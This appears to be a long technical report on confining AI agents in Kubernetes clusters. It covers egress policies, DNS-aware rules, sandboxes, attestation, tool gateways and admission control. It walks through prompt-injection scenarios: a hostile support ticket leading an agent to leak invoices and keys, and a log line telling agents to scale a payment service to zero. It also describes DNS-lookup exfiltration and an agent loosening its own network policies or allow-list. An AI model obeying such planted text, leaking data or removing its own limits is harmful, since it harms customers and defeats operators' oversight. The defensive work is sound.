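Docker's proxy can run a command on the developer's computer to fetch a fresh secret. Docker warns users to keep the program files for that command out of any folder that the sandbox can change. Otherwise a deceived agent could rewrite the program, and the developer's computer would run the attacker's code outside the sandbox with access to the developer's keys.

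## How is an agent's network reach limited?

A credential proxy can keep the billing key from the support agent, but the agent still reads customers' invoices. If its pod can connect to any address, a ticket containing malicious instructions can make it send those invoices to an attacker. Operators can prevent this by limiting egress, the network traffic that leaves a workload.

### Default-deny in both directions

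Under default-deny, a workload can make or receive only the connections that operators have listed. Kubernetes starts from the opposite position. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod accepts every incoming connection and can open any outgoing one until a NetworkPolicy, a set of traffic rules for a group of pods, applies to it. This policy puts every pod in the agents' namespace under default-deny:

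```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-all
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}                  # every pod in the namespace
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]   # incoming and outgoing traffic
```

The policy contains no rules that permit anything, so it blocks both directions. Operators then add policies for the connections that agents need. These policies are additive, which means that if one permits a connection, no other NetworkPolicy can forbid it. One careless rule that opened the whole internet would undo any number of strict ones. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, also has a cluster-wide policy type whose deny rules override the policies in every namespace, as AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* explains. (AWS is Amazon's cloud division.)

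Limits on outgoing traffic stop a deceived agent from sending data to unlisted destinations, and limits on incoming traffic stop other workloads from sending the agent instructions. A connection between two pods needs permission at both ends, so the tool gateway must also have a rule that accepts calls from agents, though replies need no separate rule.

A default-deny policy can appear to work without being enforced. Kubernetes accepts a NetworkPolicy even if the cluster has no network plugin to enforce it. A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while, and most plugins don't apply policies to pods that share their machine's network connection. Amazon's built-in plugin doesn't apply them to standalone pods, which no Kubernetes controller manages, so a platform that created such a pod for each task could run all its agents there without any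 network limits. The simplest check is to start an agent's pod and try to reach an unlisted address from it.

### A policy for one agent, rule by rule

Suppose the support agent needs only to look up hostnames, call the tool gateway and send its context to a model on Bedrock, Amazon's model service. Podala Narasimha gives a policy for an agent like this. It uses Cilium, an open-source network plugin with more detailed rules than NetworkPolicy. Here are its outgoing rules, with comments added:

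```yaml
egress:
  # 1. Look up names, using only the cluster's DNS server
  - toEndpoints:
      - matchLabels:
          k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: kube-system
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    toPorts:
      - ports: [{port: "53", protocol: ANY}]
        rules:
          dns: [{matchPattern: "*"}]
  # 2. Call the tool gateway
  - toEndpoints:
      - matchLabels:
          k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: agentgateway-system
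    toPorts:
      - ports: [{port: "8080", protocol: TCP}]
  # 3. Call one model endpoint over an encrypted connection
  - toFQDNs:
      - matchName: bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com
    toPorts:
      - ports: [{port: "443", protocol: TCP}]
```

DNS translates hostnames into numerical addresses. Default-deny blocks it too, so without rule 1 the agent could not look up the model's address. The asterisk permits lookups of any name, which an attacker can exploit to leak data.

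Rule 2 covers every pod in the gateway's namespace that listens on port 8080. Operators should keep other software out of that namespace or add a label that only the gateway has. Rule 3 names a single host by its fully qualified domain name (FQDN), which is its complete hostname.

No rule allows connections to the Kubernetes API server, the billing service or the rest of the internet, so the agent cannot reach them. In the support-ticket attack, the command meant to send out the billing key could still look up the attacker's address, but the connection would fail. Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies* demonstrates this with a pod that may reach only `api.github.com`. A request to that host succeeds, and one to `support.github.com` times out after five seconds.

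### From hostnames to addresses

A standard NetworkPolicy could express rule 2 but not rule 3, because it identifies pods by their labels and everything outside the cluster by address. A cloud service's addresses can change often, and an outdated list would cut the agent off from its model. Operators could permit the provider's whole address range instead, but an attacker might rent a machine in that range.

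DNS-aware policies keep the list of addresses current by watching name lookups. Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* describes how this works:

1. The agent asks the cluster's DNS server for the model's address.
2. A DNS proxy on the agent's machine intercepts the question and refuses it if the policy doesn't permit that name.
3. The DNS server answers. The proxy records the addresses and how long the answer is valid.
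4. The agent opens a connection. Cilium compares the destination with the addresses it has recorded for permitted names and drops the traffic if none match.

The final check uses only the address, so it cannot distinguish between two sites at the same address. Shared addresses are common because content delivery networks serve many companies' websites from the same machines. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* gives the example of a rule that permits `compute.googleapis.com`, which manages virtual machines, but also lets the pod reach Google's other cloud services.

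The method also depends on the DNS server returning correct addresses. If operators let the agent query a server that an attacker runs, that server could return the attacker's address as the model's, and Cilium would record it and permit the connection. Cilium's documentation therefore recommends intercepting lookups only to the cluster's DNS server, as rule 1 does.

### What an egress proxy adds

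An egress proxy is a server that forwards an agent's requests to the outside world and checks each one against a list of hosts. A NetworkPolicy then lets the agent reach outside hosts only through the proxy. It can block other outside traffic but cannot redirect it to the proxy, so a program that ignores its proxy settings fails to connect.

The agent tells the proxy which host to connect to, so the proxy can distinguish sites that share an address. The proxy looks up the address itself after checking the list, so the agent no longer needs to look up outside names. If the proxy decrypts traffic, as a credential proxy often must, it can also restrict methods and paths, limit upload size and log what the agent sends.

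A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the hostname the agent provides. On some shared servers, a malicious program can give a permitted hostname when it connects and then request a different site inside the encrypted connection.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes an egress proxy for agents that uses the open-source program Squid. The design blocks traffic if Squid crashes, which protects data but stops any agent work that needs outside access until someone restarts the proxy.

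NVIDIA's open-source sandbox, OpenShell, also checks which program is connecting. A connection succeeds only if the destination and the program appear in the same policy entry, according to NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent sandbox enforces per-binary network allowlists to prevent data exfiltration?* (2026). For example, a policy could let the version-control program Git reach a code-hosting site but block a script written by the agent. This stops a simple script from uploading files, but an attacker could still get the agent to run Git with harmful arguments.

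### Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Amazon's built-in policies can filter by hostname on EKS Auto Mode machines, which Amazon manages for the customer, but not on standard EKS machines. AWS announced the hostname rules in December 2025 (*Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies*). Podala Narasimha's statement that the built-in policies cannot filter by hostname is therefore true only of standard machines. In a cluster with both kinds, the rules have no effect on the standard machines (AWS, *Use Network Policies with EKS Auto Mode*), so operators must make sure that agents run only on Auto Mode machines.

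| | Amazon EKS | Microsoft AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What hostname rules require | Auto Mode; elsewhere, Cilium or an egress proxy | A paid add-on and Azure's Cilium-based networking | Google's Dataplane V2 networking |
| Names a pod can look up | Those on the allow-list | Those that match listed patterns | Any |
| Documented limit | No effect on standard machines | Possible slowdown above 1,000 requests a second | 50 addresses per policy and 100 per hostname |
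| Private route to the provider's models | PrivateLink | Private Endpoint | Private Service Connect |

The paper gives Google's limit as 50 resolved addresses per hostname, but Google's documentation applies that limit to a whole policy. The difference matters for agents with long allow-lists, because a policy that named 25 hosts would have room for an average of only two addresses each, and large services often use more.

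The paper also reports that Microsoft's service may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests a second per pod, which matches Microsoft's documentation. An agent that waits for a model between steps is unlikely to come near this rate, but a proxy pod that serves hundreds of agents might. Microsoft also doesn't support the bare asterisk in rule 1, so an operator who copied the policy to Azure would have to list narrower lookup patterns, which would be safer.

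Changing a policy may not cut off an agent immediately. On Google's service, open connections stay open after an operator deletes the rule that allowed them. In Kubernetes, this behaviour depends on the network plugin. An operator who finds a compromised agent should therefore stop its pod as well as tighten its rules.

### Private endpoints and perimeters

A private endpoint gives a cloud service an address inside the customer's network. The agent can then reach its model without a route to the public internet, and the allow-list can include the private address. However, a private route does not by itself control whose account the agent uses, so a request with an attacker's key could also travel along it.

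A perimeter around cloud services can address this problem. Google's version, VPC Service Controls, limits where data can go even if the caller has valid credentials. It could stop an agent from copying invoices from the company's storage to a stranger's storage on the same service.

Perimeters also have gaps. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* says that VPC Service Controls does not use pods' federated identities to enforce access control on requests that cross a perimeter. A company should test such requests before relying on a perimeter. Google's perimeter also covers only Google's services, so it does not stop an agent from sending data to GitHub or Slack.

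### The machine metadata service

The cloud's metadata service, usually at the address `169.254.169.254`, can issue the machine's credentials. On AWS, each machine in a cluster needs cloud permissions to start up and assign addresses to pods. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* advises against letting pods use these permissions. Even if operators had given an agent its own narrow identity, a deceived agent could request the machine's credentials and leak them in a reply to a customer.

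The example policy should block this request because none of its rules permits the address. If operators let a research agent browse the web through a rule that permits all addresses, that rule will also permit the metadata address unless they explicitly exclude it.

The cloud providers also offer protection outside the network policy:

- **Amazon:** AWS's *Identity and Access Management* recommends requiring the newer version of the metadata service and setting its hop limit to 1. A reply can then travel only as far as the machine, and a pod is one hop further away. Pods that depended on the machine's permissions will stop working.
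- **Microsoft:** All pods can reach the service by default. Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)* describes a switch that blocks them, but Microsoft does not intend preview features for production, and this one is incompatible with add-ons such as Azure Policy. The company's general advice is to block the address with a network policy in every user namespace.
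- **Google:** With workload identity switched on, a replacement metadata server answers with credentials for the pod's own identity. Pods on the machine's own network are an exception. An agent that gets its Google credentials this way may need a rule that permits the address.

### Traffic between agents

The example policy has no rule allowing calls between agents, so agents in the same namespace cannot contact each other directly. In Podala Narasimha's design, the planner's requests to the reader agent go through the gateway, so the reader's pod needs only one incoming rule, for the gateway. If agents could connect freely, an attacker who had manipulated the reader could use it to send hostile text directly to every other agent.

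Network policies identify pods by their labels, but anyone who can create pods in the right namespace can give a pod the label the policy requires. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends adding mutual TLS so that the gateway can verify the caller's identity. The network policy is still useful because it blocks callers that don't match before the gateway has to process anything they send.

### NVIDIA's path into and out of the corporate network

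NVIDIA separates internet traffic from traffic to its internal services. A firewall outside the user's virtual machine allows internet requests only to listed destinations, such as code repositories and model services. Neither the user nor the agent can request a new host during a session.

The virtual machine has no direct route to the corporate network, so the agent's requests to internal services go through the access broker that employees use to log in:

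workspace → reverse tunnel → access broker → jump host → internal service

A reverse tunnel carries requests back along a connection that someone opened from outside. A jump host is a guarded machine that all traffic entering a network must pass through. In its deployment steps for Azure, NVIDIA also blocks the virtual machine from reaching the company's internal address ranges, so that the agent cannot bypass the broker. It also gives the machine no public entry point.

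This arrangement gives the company one place to authenticate users and to log and end their sessions. If the company withdraws an employee's login rights, the broker must drop the session within seconds, and the agent loses its route to every internal service.

However, if the broker or the jump hosts failed, every agent would lose access to internal services. All sessions also pass through the same pair of jump hosts, so an internal service probably cannot distinguish agents by network address and needs a token that identifies the agent. An assistant that works overnight may lose internal access because the tunnel is tied to a session and NVIDIA wants sessions to be short.

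### Leaks through permitted destinations

A permitted host may serve many customers, so a hostname rule, like a credential proxy's list of hosts, cannot distinguish the company's GitHub repositories from an attacker's. A proxy that decrypts traffic can limit the agent to the company's paths and account, but the company has to protect that proxy and update its rules as the service changes.

The model endpoint receives whatever is in the agent's context, including customer records and any key a tool has printed. Podala Narasimha lists this as a remaining risk because the agent cannot work without its model. He would remove keys and personal data from logs before the agent reads them, and rely on contracts and rules about where the provider keeps data. Removing too much would make the agent less useful, since the support agent cannot settle an invoice dispute without seeing the amounts. NVIDIA's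 design also allows the company to run the model on its own hardware. This keeps the context in-house, but the company has to buy and run the hardware and may have to accept a weaker model.

DNS lookups also send data out of the network. Someone who owns the domain `attacker.example` can run the DNS server that handles lookups for it. An attacker could have the agent encode the billing key as letters and digits and look up a name such as `k7f3q9.attacker.example`. The cluster's DNS server would forward the lookup until it reached the attacker's server, which would record the name and the key inside it. Rules that limit which hosts the agent can connect to would not stop this, because the agent never connects to the attacker's server. A hostname can have about 250 characters, so one lookup is enough to send many kinds of API key. At 100 bytes per lookup, a one-megabyte customer file would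 take 10,000 lookups.

Rule 1 in the example policy permits this leak, and so do hostname policies on Google's service, which don't restrict DNS lookups. GitHub's proxy design limits agents to trusted DNS servers. That stops them from querying the attacker's server directly, but a trusted public server would normally still forward the query to it. AWS offers a DNS firewall that blocks known malicious domains across a company's cloud network, though an attacker can register a new one.

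A better defence is to refuse lookups of all names that the agent doesn't need. In the example, the operator could replace the asterisk with the model's hostname and a pattern for names inside the cluster:

```yaml
dns:
  - matchName: bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com
  - matchPattern: "*.*.svc.cluster.local."
```

Restricting name lookups with Cilium requires some troubleshooting. Programs often look up several versions of a name, and programs in containers based on Alpine Linux may stop when Cilium refuses the first version, even if the policy permits the next.

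Strict lists also block legitimate work. A coding agent may need documentation or a software package from an unlisted site. Permitting a public package registry would make more packages available, but outsiders can publish there, and a package can run code during installation. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends allowing packages only from validated repositories and blocking installation from arbitrary web addresses. A company could keep approved packages on an internal server, but staff would have to review updates, and developers would wait longer for new versions. A separate agent with web access but no private data could fetch documentation, although the pages might still contain hostile instructions.

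NVIDIA's security testers report that strict egress rules made their attacks slower and less reliable. They could not open a direct connection from the agent's environment to their own computers, so they had to work through the agent, which sometimes began refusing requests. They still persuaded agents to reveal several secrets in the chat, a channel much like the support agent's replies to customers.

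## What must be trusted for these limits to hold?

A network rule restrains the support agent only if the agent cannot alter the rule or the software that enforces it. Its certificate and the proxy that holds the billing key depend on other software in the same way. Security engineers call the parts that must work correctly the trusted computing base. For an agent in an ordinary container, it includes at least these components:

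| Component | What it contributes | What an attacker who controlled it could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and firmware | Keep the memory of different programs and virtual machines apart | Every limit on that machine |
| Host kernel | Separates containers, filters their traffic and identifies the process requesting a certificate | Identity, network rules and hidden secrets for every ordinary container on that machine |
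| Container runtime | Starts each pod with the isolation that operators chose | The sandbox, by starting the agent without it |
| Cluster control plane | Stores the cluster's configuration and issues service-account tokens | Permissions, network policies and stored secrets across the cluster |
| Identity issuer | Signs certificates and tokens | Identity, by naming an attacker's program as any workload |
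| Proxy or tool gateway | Holds keys and checks requests | Hidden secrets and the rules on their use |
| Policy store | Holds allow-lists and permission rules | Any limit, by changing the rule that sets it |

An attacker who takes over one machine's kernel gains control of the workloads on that machine, while one who controls the identity issuer can impersonate workloads everywhere. The policy store is an attractive target because the other components enforce whatever it contains.

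Adding controls adds components that must be trusted. Podala Narasimha lists flaws in sandbox software and policy engines among the remaining risks of his design. He also warns that policies in different tools may become inconsistent over time, so operators need to test them together.

### Why ordinary containers share a kernel

A container is a group of ordinary processes to which Linux gives a restricted view of the machine. These processes make system calls to the host's kernel for operations such as opening a file. A container can therefore start without booting its own operating system, but *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug affecting one container affects every container on the host.

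Red Hat (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*. An engineer ran the same coding agent in three pods. One used Kata Containers, one used NVIDIA's OpenShell with a strict list of destinations, and one used both. He then tried two attacks in each pod:

| Attack | Kata alone | OpenShell alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the pod's environment variables to another pod | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
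| Use a Linux kernel flaw to alter data that other containers read | Contained | Succeeded | Contained |

OpenShell's controls and its proxy all depend on the kernel behaving correctly. Red Hat warns that a more targeted attack might have altered the proxy. The vulnerable code had been in Linux since 2017. The engineer ran the attack commands directly, without the model, and tried only one attack of each kind. The test shows that the two controls cover different attacks, but it doesn't measure how often either would fail.

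### A second kernel

gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent's code and the host. gVisor's *Introduction to gVisor security* describes a program called the Sentry, which runs in user space, where ordinary applications run, and does a kernel's job for the container. Suppose a script that the agent wrote opens a file. gVisor intercepts the system call, and the Sentry handles it with its own code. If the file is on the host, a companion process can supply it, provided that the container's configuration allows access.

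The Sentry never passes the script's system calls through to the host, but it makes some calls of its own from a short permitted list. To escape, an attacker would therefore have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. The Sentry's developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in kernels.

Kata Containers runs each pod in its own small virtual machine, so an attacker who exploits a kernel bug controls only that pod's kernel and still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

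The projects disagree about which method is safer. The Agent Sandbox documentation describes Kata as the strongest boundary and suggests it for highly untrusted code. gVisor's *Security Model* says that virtualization hardware does not by itself make a system more or less secure, because the code that imitates disks, displays and other devices for a virtual machine can also have bugs. Recent evidence gives this argument some support. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

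The choice of hypervisor may therefore matter as much as the choice between Kata and gVisor. Of the four hypervisors Kata supports, QEMU has the most features. Firecracker emulates very few devices and cannot share folders with the host, which leaves an attacker less code to probe.

Neither method controls where the agent may send data, and gVisor relies on the host for network rules and limits on memory and processor time. Operators can also reduce the damage from an escape by running sandboxes on separate machines from the tool servers and proxies. An attacker who broke out would then find other sandboxes on the machine, but not the billing key.

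### The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project

Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes community project, gives operators a standard way to create isolated environments for agents and their code. It relies on gVisor, Kata or standard containers for the isolation itself. Without gVisor or Kata, the agent runs in an ordinary container with a shared kernel.

Podala Narasimha's sample configuration shows what a hardened sandbox needs. This is the central part of it, with comments added:

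```yaml
runtimeClassName: gvisor              # use a second kernel
automountServiceAccountToken: false   # no Kubernetes token in the pod
containers:
  - name: runtime
    securityContext:
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true    # scripts cannot change installed programs
    resources:
      limits:                         # one processor core, 1 GiB of memory
        {cpu: "1", memory: 1Gi, ephemeral-storage: 512Mi}
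    volumeMounts:                     # the only folder for new files
      - {name: scratch, mountPath: /workspace}
```

A script in this sandbox can save files in `/workspace`, but they are deleted with the pod. The resource limits stop a runaway script from starving other workloads. The sample also identifies the container image by its cryptographic fingerprint, so nobody can substitute another image under the same name.

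Podala Narasimha wants a new sandbox for every session, because files left by one user could affect the next. The software does not enforce this. It can resume a suspended sandbox with its saved files, and a sandbox without an expiry time lasts until someone deletes it.

*Running Agents on Kubernetes with Agent Sandbox* (Kubernetes, 2026) reports that starting a pod takes about a second. A pre-warmed pool avoids the wait by keeping sandboxes running before anyone needs them. The platform team writes a template for the sandboxes, and a program that claims one can receive it within milliseconds.

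Agent Sandbox's defaults are mostly cautious. According to its *Runtime API*, sandboxes made from a template have no service-account token unless the template asks for one. When a program claims a sandbox, it cannot add environment variables or storage volumes, so it cannot use them to pass in a key.

Two defaults need attention, however. The standard network policy blocks internal addresses and the metadata service but allows the whole public internet, so a deceived agent could send data to an attacker. Operators can block all outgoing traffic by supplying their own policy with an empty list of permitted destinations. Also by default, when operators change a template to fix a vulnerable image, sandboxes already waiting in the pool keep the old one. If 20 are waiting, the next 20 sessions could all run the vulnerable image unless operators delete those sandboxes or choose the setting that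 replaces them immediately.

### What the cloud services manage

The three large cloud services all run the Kubernetes control plane for the customer, but they differ in how much of the sandbox they manage. The table follows Podala Narasimha's comparison from October 2026:

| | Amazon EKS | Microsoft AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation software | The customer installs gVisor or Kata | Managed Kata, on machines running Azure Linux | Managed gVisor |
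| Agent Sandbox | The customer installs it | The customer installs it | Managed add-on with pre-warmed pools |
| Where the link between a service account and its cloud permissions is set | A Pod Identity association or the role's trust policy | A federated credential in Entra ID | A Google IAM policy |

On Amazon's service, the customer must also patch the isolation software, and a company that patches late may run agents in a sandbox with a published flaw. With a managed sandbox, the provider does more of this work, and the customer must trust the provider to do it well.

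### What isolation costs

A second kernel slows some work much more than other work. gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains that calculations run at normal speed because the processor executes them directly, while system calls, file operations and network traffic pass through extra software. The slowdown will be noticeable when an agent installs thousands of small files, but probably not when it mostly waits for a model. Maiti found that gVisor added only 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection.

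Independent measurements of overhead are scarce. Edera's *Faster Than runc* reports processor overhead of 13% for gVisor and 4% for Kata, and disk access overhead of 12–16% for Kata. Edera sells a competing product, and its figure for gVisor is hard to reconcile with the gVisor project's own account unless the benchmark made many system calls. A company would learn more by timing its own agents' usual tasks.

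Start-up time matters more if every tool call gets a fresh sandbox. If each sandbox takes one second to start, 60 calls would add a minute to a ten-minute task, whereas a single sandbox for the session would add one second. Small virtual machines do not have to be much slower to start than containers. *Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

### Who may change the limits

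An agent that can edit its own namespace may be able to remove its limits without breaking into anything. Because network policies are additive, an agent with permission to create one could give itself access to the whole internet. With permission to create pods, it could start one under a more powerful service account in the same namespace and use that account's cloud access.

The platform team should therefore own the allow-lists, service accounts and identity links, and agents' accounts should not have permission to change them. Podala Narasimha gives agents read-only access by default and forbids them to edit the cluster's permission rules. His list of forbidden permissions does not include network policies, so a company that lets an agent write to its namespace should add them to the list.

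The cloud side of the identity link provides some protection. If the agent changes its service account's settings to name a more powerful role, the cloud provider should still refuse unless that role accepts the agent's account. A role that accepts every account in the namespace lacks this protection.

Operators also need to protect the repository that holds the policies. In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent may propose changes to approved repositories without asking first, and a person reviews each proposal before it takes effect. If the approved repositories include the one with the agent's own allow-list, a deceived agent could propose adding an attacker's host under a harmless description, and a hurried reviewer might accept it. The safest course is to keep that repository out of the agent's approved set. Developers will then have to wait for the platform team when an agent needs a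 new destination.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) describes a design for agents in regulated industries that separates those who write policy, the software that enforces it and those who audit the results. The enforcing software can verify a policy's signature but does not have the key to sign a new one. An attacker who took over that software could ignore the rules on that machine but could not issue false rules to other machines.

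### What hardware-backed attestation adds

SPIRE relies on the host's kernel to report which process is requesting a certificate, so an attacker who controls the kernel can collect the certificates and private keys of every workload registered on that machine.

Confidential computing removes the need to trust the host's kernel and hypervisor to keep the workload's data secret. The processor creates a trusted execution environment, often a whole virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read or alter. The processor can also produce signed evidence of the software that the environment started with.

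Novak, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Workload Identity Reference Architecture*, apply this evidence to workload identity. For the support agent, the process would look like this:

1. The agent's environment starts, and the hardware measures its software by computing a cryptographic fingerprint.
2. A verifier checks the signed measurement against the values that the company expects.
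3. The identity issuer applies its own policy to the verifier's result and, if satisfied, issues a credential.
4. The private key stays inside the protected environment, so an attacker who controls the host cannot copy it.

Each credential would also come with a record identifying the software's components, the verifier and the rules in force when the issuer approved the request. An investigator could then find out why a particular agent had received access.

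The document by Novak and colleagues is an early draft that expired in December 2025. Its security considerations section is empty, and it leaves for later the case of a workload that spans several protected environments.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a prototype from November 2026, uses two such environments. The agent runs in one protected virtual machine, and the software that checks its requests runs in another. An agent that took over the kernel of a shared machine could also take over the checks. In Airlock, the agent can reach files and the network only through the other machine, which holds the keys and policies.

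The host can still shut the agent down, but it cannot read the traffic between the two machines. The checking machine also sends its log to an append-only ledger elsewhere, and it waits for the ledger to record each new encrypted web connection before opening it. If an attacker later took over the checking machine, the limits it enforces would fail, but the earlier records would survive in the ledger.

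Abdollahi and colleagues found that file performance and response time for small messages worsened by less than 15%, while network throughput fell by 51–70%. They expect these slowdowns to have little effect on typical agent tasks. The figures are approximate because they used a development board that imitates the Arm security features they needed, which no commercial processor yet had. AMD and Intel sell processors with comparable features, but Airlock would need both companies' cooperation to run on them.

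Trusted hardware also has flaws. Sharma cites StackWarp, a 2026 vulnerability that let attackers interfere with protected virtual machines on several generations of AMD processors until companies installed new firmware. He also says confidential machines cost 10–20% more than ordinary ones.

Even with perfect hardware, attestation could not show how a model will behave. Abdollahi and colleagues state that attestation proves neither that an agent is honest nor that the measured software remains uncompromised. A company that runs its own model could include the model's files in the measurement. This would establish which model was running, but not how it would respond to a hostile ticket.

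Sharma's design has the same limitation, although it restricts the actions that a model can express. In his medical example, a dose within the permitted range may still harm a patient who takes another drug. The system would carry out the order and sign a compliance record showing no violation, because the hardware secures "the pipeline mechanics, not the semantic payload".

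## What do per-action checks add to cluster-level limits?

Even if the support agent has a verified identity, a short list of allowed destinations and no readable keys, and the software enforcing these limits works correctly, its job still requires it to use the billing service. A network rule that lets it call the tool gateway allows both a request for one invoice and a request to refund every customer.

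Identity, network rules and hidden keys are cluster-level limits. Operators set them in advance to fix what an agent can reach, regardless of its task. A per-action check decides at run time whether to allow a tool call, based on its arguments and who requested it.

A per-action rule can be much narrower than a cluster-level limit, which has to permit everything a legitimate task might need. But whoever writes the rule has to anticipate the harmful argument, while a cluster-level limit works even against attacks nobody foresaw.

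### One call through the tool gateway

Podala Narasimha gives the open-source program agentgateway as an example of a tool gateway. In his design, a call passes through the gateway as follows:

1. The agent sends the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. The gateway authenticates the agent by its workload identity and the user by a token, which it can exchange for a narrower one.
3. The gateway builds a decision request that lists the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and facts about the session.
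4. A policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent or Amazon's Cedar, checks the request against its rules without consulting a language model.
5. The gateway allows the call, refuses it or holds it until a person approves.
6. If the call goes ahead, the tool server carries it out with its own credentials, and the gateway returns the result to the agent.
7. The gateway logs the call and the decision under a number that links them to the rest of the task.

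A decision request might look like this:

```json
{
  "agent": "planner",
  "user": "alert-service",
  "tool": "k8s_scale",
  "args": {"namespace": "prod-payments", "name": "checkout", "replicas": 0},
  "session": {"id": "incident-1042"}
}
```

The agent is asking to run zero copies of a shop's checkout service, which would shut the service down. The tool's name doesn't reveal this, since scaling a service is routine work. A list of permitted tools would not prevent the shutdown, because the harm comes from the number of copies requested.

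Podala Narasimha's sample policy gives these answers:

| Call | Answer |
|---|---|
| Read logs or metrics in one of the agent's namespaces | Allow |
| Propose a configuration change in an approved repository | Allow, because a person reviews it before it takes effect |
| Restart or rescale a service in one of the agent's production namespaces | Hold for approval |
| Scale any service to zero | Refuse |
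| Act on a namespace outside the agent's list | Refuse |
| Anything else | Refuse |

The sample compares the replica count with the number 0. If the tool server also accepted the text "0", the gateway would hold a call with that value for approval instead of refusing it. The gateway should therefore check arguments against the tool's declared format before applying its rules.

The gateway also guards against changes to tool descriptions. A model reads these to decide how to use each tool, so an attacker who controls a tool server can hide instructions in them. The gateway stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each description when staff approve it, and cuts off the server if the description later changes. It can also remove suspicious formatting from the tools' replies, although Podala Narasimha doesn't count this as a boundary, because hostile text can survive it.

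### A log line that shuts down a payment service

In one of Podala Narasimha's attack scenarios, an attacker controls a program in the `prod-payments` namespace. The attacker uses a line in the program's log to tell any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. Other attackers might not need to control a program, because software often logs text that visitors send.

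An agent investigating a fault reads the log. If the model obeys, the call meets these controls:

| Control | What it can check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity | The planner's genuine certificate | Lets the call through |
| Network rules | A permitted connection to the gateway | Let the call through |
| Separate reader agent | The log text, which it summarises for the planner | May drop the instruction, but this depends on a model |
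| Tool gateway | The tool, the namespace and the number 0 | Refuses the call |
| Kubernetes permissions | A tool server's account that may scale services | Would let the change through |
| Admission rule, as published | A change made from outside the agents' namespace | Would not apply |
| Admission rule that also covers tool servers | A change to zero replicas | Should refuse the change |
| Monitoring | A run of refused calls | Alerts staff |

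In the sample configuration, only the gateway reliably stops the attack. Even without the rule against scaling to zero, the gateway would have held the call, because any scaling in production needs approval. But the engineer reviewing the call would then have had to notice that it scaled to zero.

An attacker could also ask for one replica, which might be far too few for a busy shop. No rule in the samples forbids this, so the engineer's judgement would be the only protection.

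The cluster-level limits let this call through, but they also stop the agent from bypassing the gateway's refusal. The agent's pod has no network route to the Kubernetes API server, so the agent cannot make the change itself. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports tests without such a barrier, in which two agent runtimes (the programs that run the agent loop) kept their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on beside an external gateway. The model used the built-in tools and never consulted the gateway.

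### Admission control

Kubernetes has its own per-action check. When a request to change the cluster arrives, the API server authenticates the caller and checks its permissions. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the server then runs admission control, which examines the change itself before it is saved.

Permissions can allow or forbid scaling in a namespace, but they cannot allow five replicas and forbid zero. An admission rule can. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes rules that run inside the API server and need no outside service. These are the parts of Podala Narasimha's rule that matter here, with comments added:

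```yaml
matchConditions:
  # Apply the rule only to accounts in the agents' namespace
  - name: only-agent-identities
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:')
validations:
  # If the request gives a replica count, it must be above zero
  - expression: >-
      request.operation == 'DELETE' ||
      !has(object.spec.replicas) || object.spec.replicas > 0
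```

The full rule also stops agents from deleting workloads and from changing workloads in the agents' own namespace or the cluster's system namespaces. The API server enforces the rule, so it works even if an attacker steals an agent account's token and calls the server directly.

Admission control covers much less than the gateway. It cannot block requests that only read data, so permissions have to stop agents from reading stored secrets. It also has no effect on the billing service or anything else outside the cluster. Admission rules cannot cover changes to the rules themselves, so operators must use permissions to protect those too.

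Kyverno's *Restrict Scale*, a sample rule for another policy tool, notes that Kubernetes handles scaling through a separate part of its interface. A rule that covers only a service's main configuration can therefore miss scaling requests. Red Hat's *OPA Gatekeeper is not enforcing deployment replicas using oc or kubectl scale* describes a replica limit that had no effect on scale commands.

Podala Narasimha's rule names both parts of the interface, but it accepts a request with no replica count. Kubernetes can omit the count from a scale request when the value is zero, so the rule may allow a service to be scaled to zero. Operators should try this on a test service before they rely on the rule.

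### Are the layers independent?

Podala Narasimha writes that the log-line attack must defeat three independent enforcement points: the gateway, the admission rule, and the separation between the reader and the planner. That separation depends partly on how a model treats quoted text, so by his own principles it cannot serve as a boundary. The admission rule, as published, would not run.

The API server skips a rule if any of its match conditions is false, according to the Kubernetes reference documentation. The rule doesn't apply here because the change comes from a tool server outside the agents' namespace. If the gateway failed, nothing else would stop the shutdown.

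If the tool servers' namespace were called `agent-tools`, a condition that covered them too would be:

```
request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:') ||
request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agent-tools:')
```

Two other routes in Podala Narasimha's design would still avoid the admission rule. He suggests that requests to the API server can carry the name of the user the agent is working for, so that Kubernetes applies that user's permissions. The rule then receives the user's name, which matches neither prefix.

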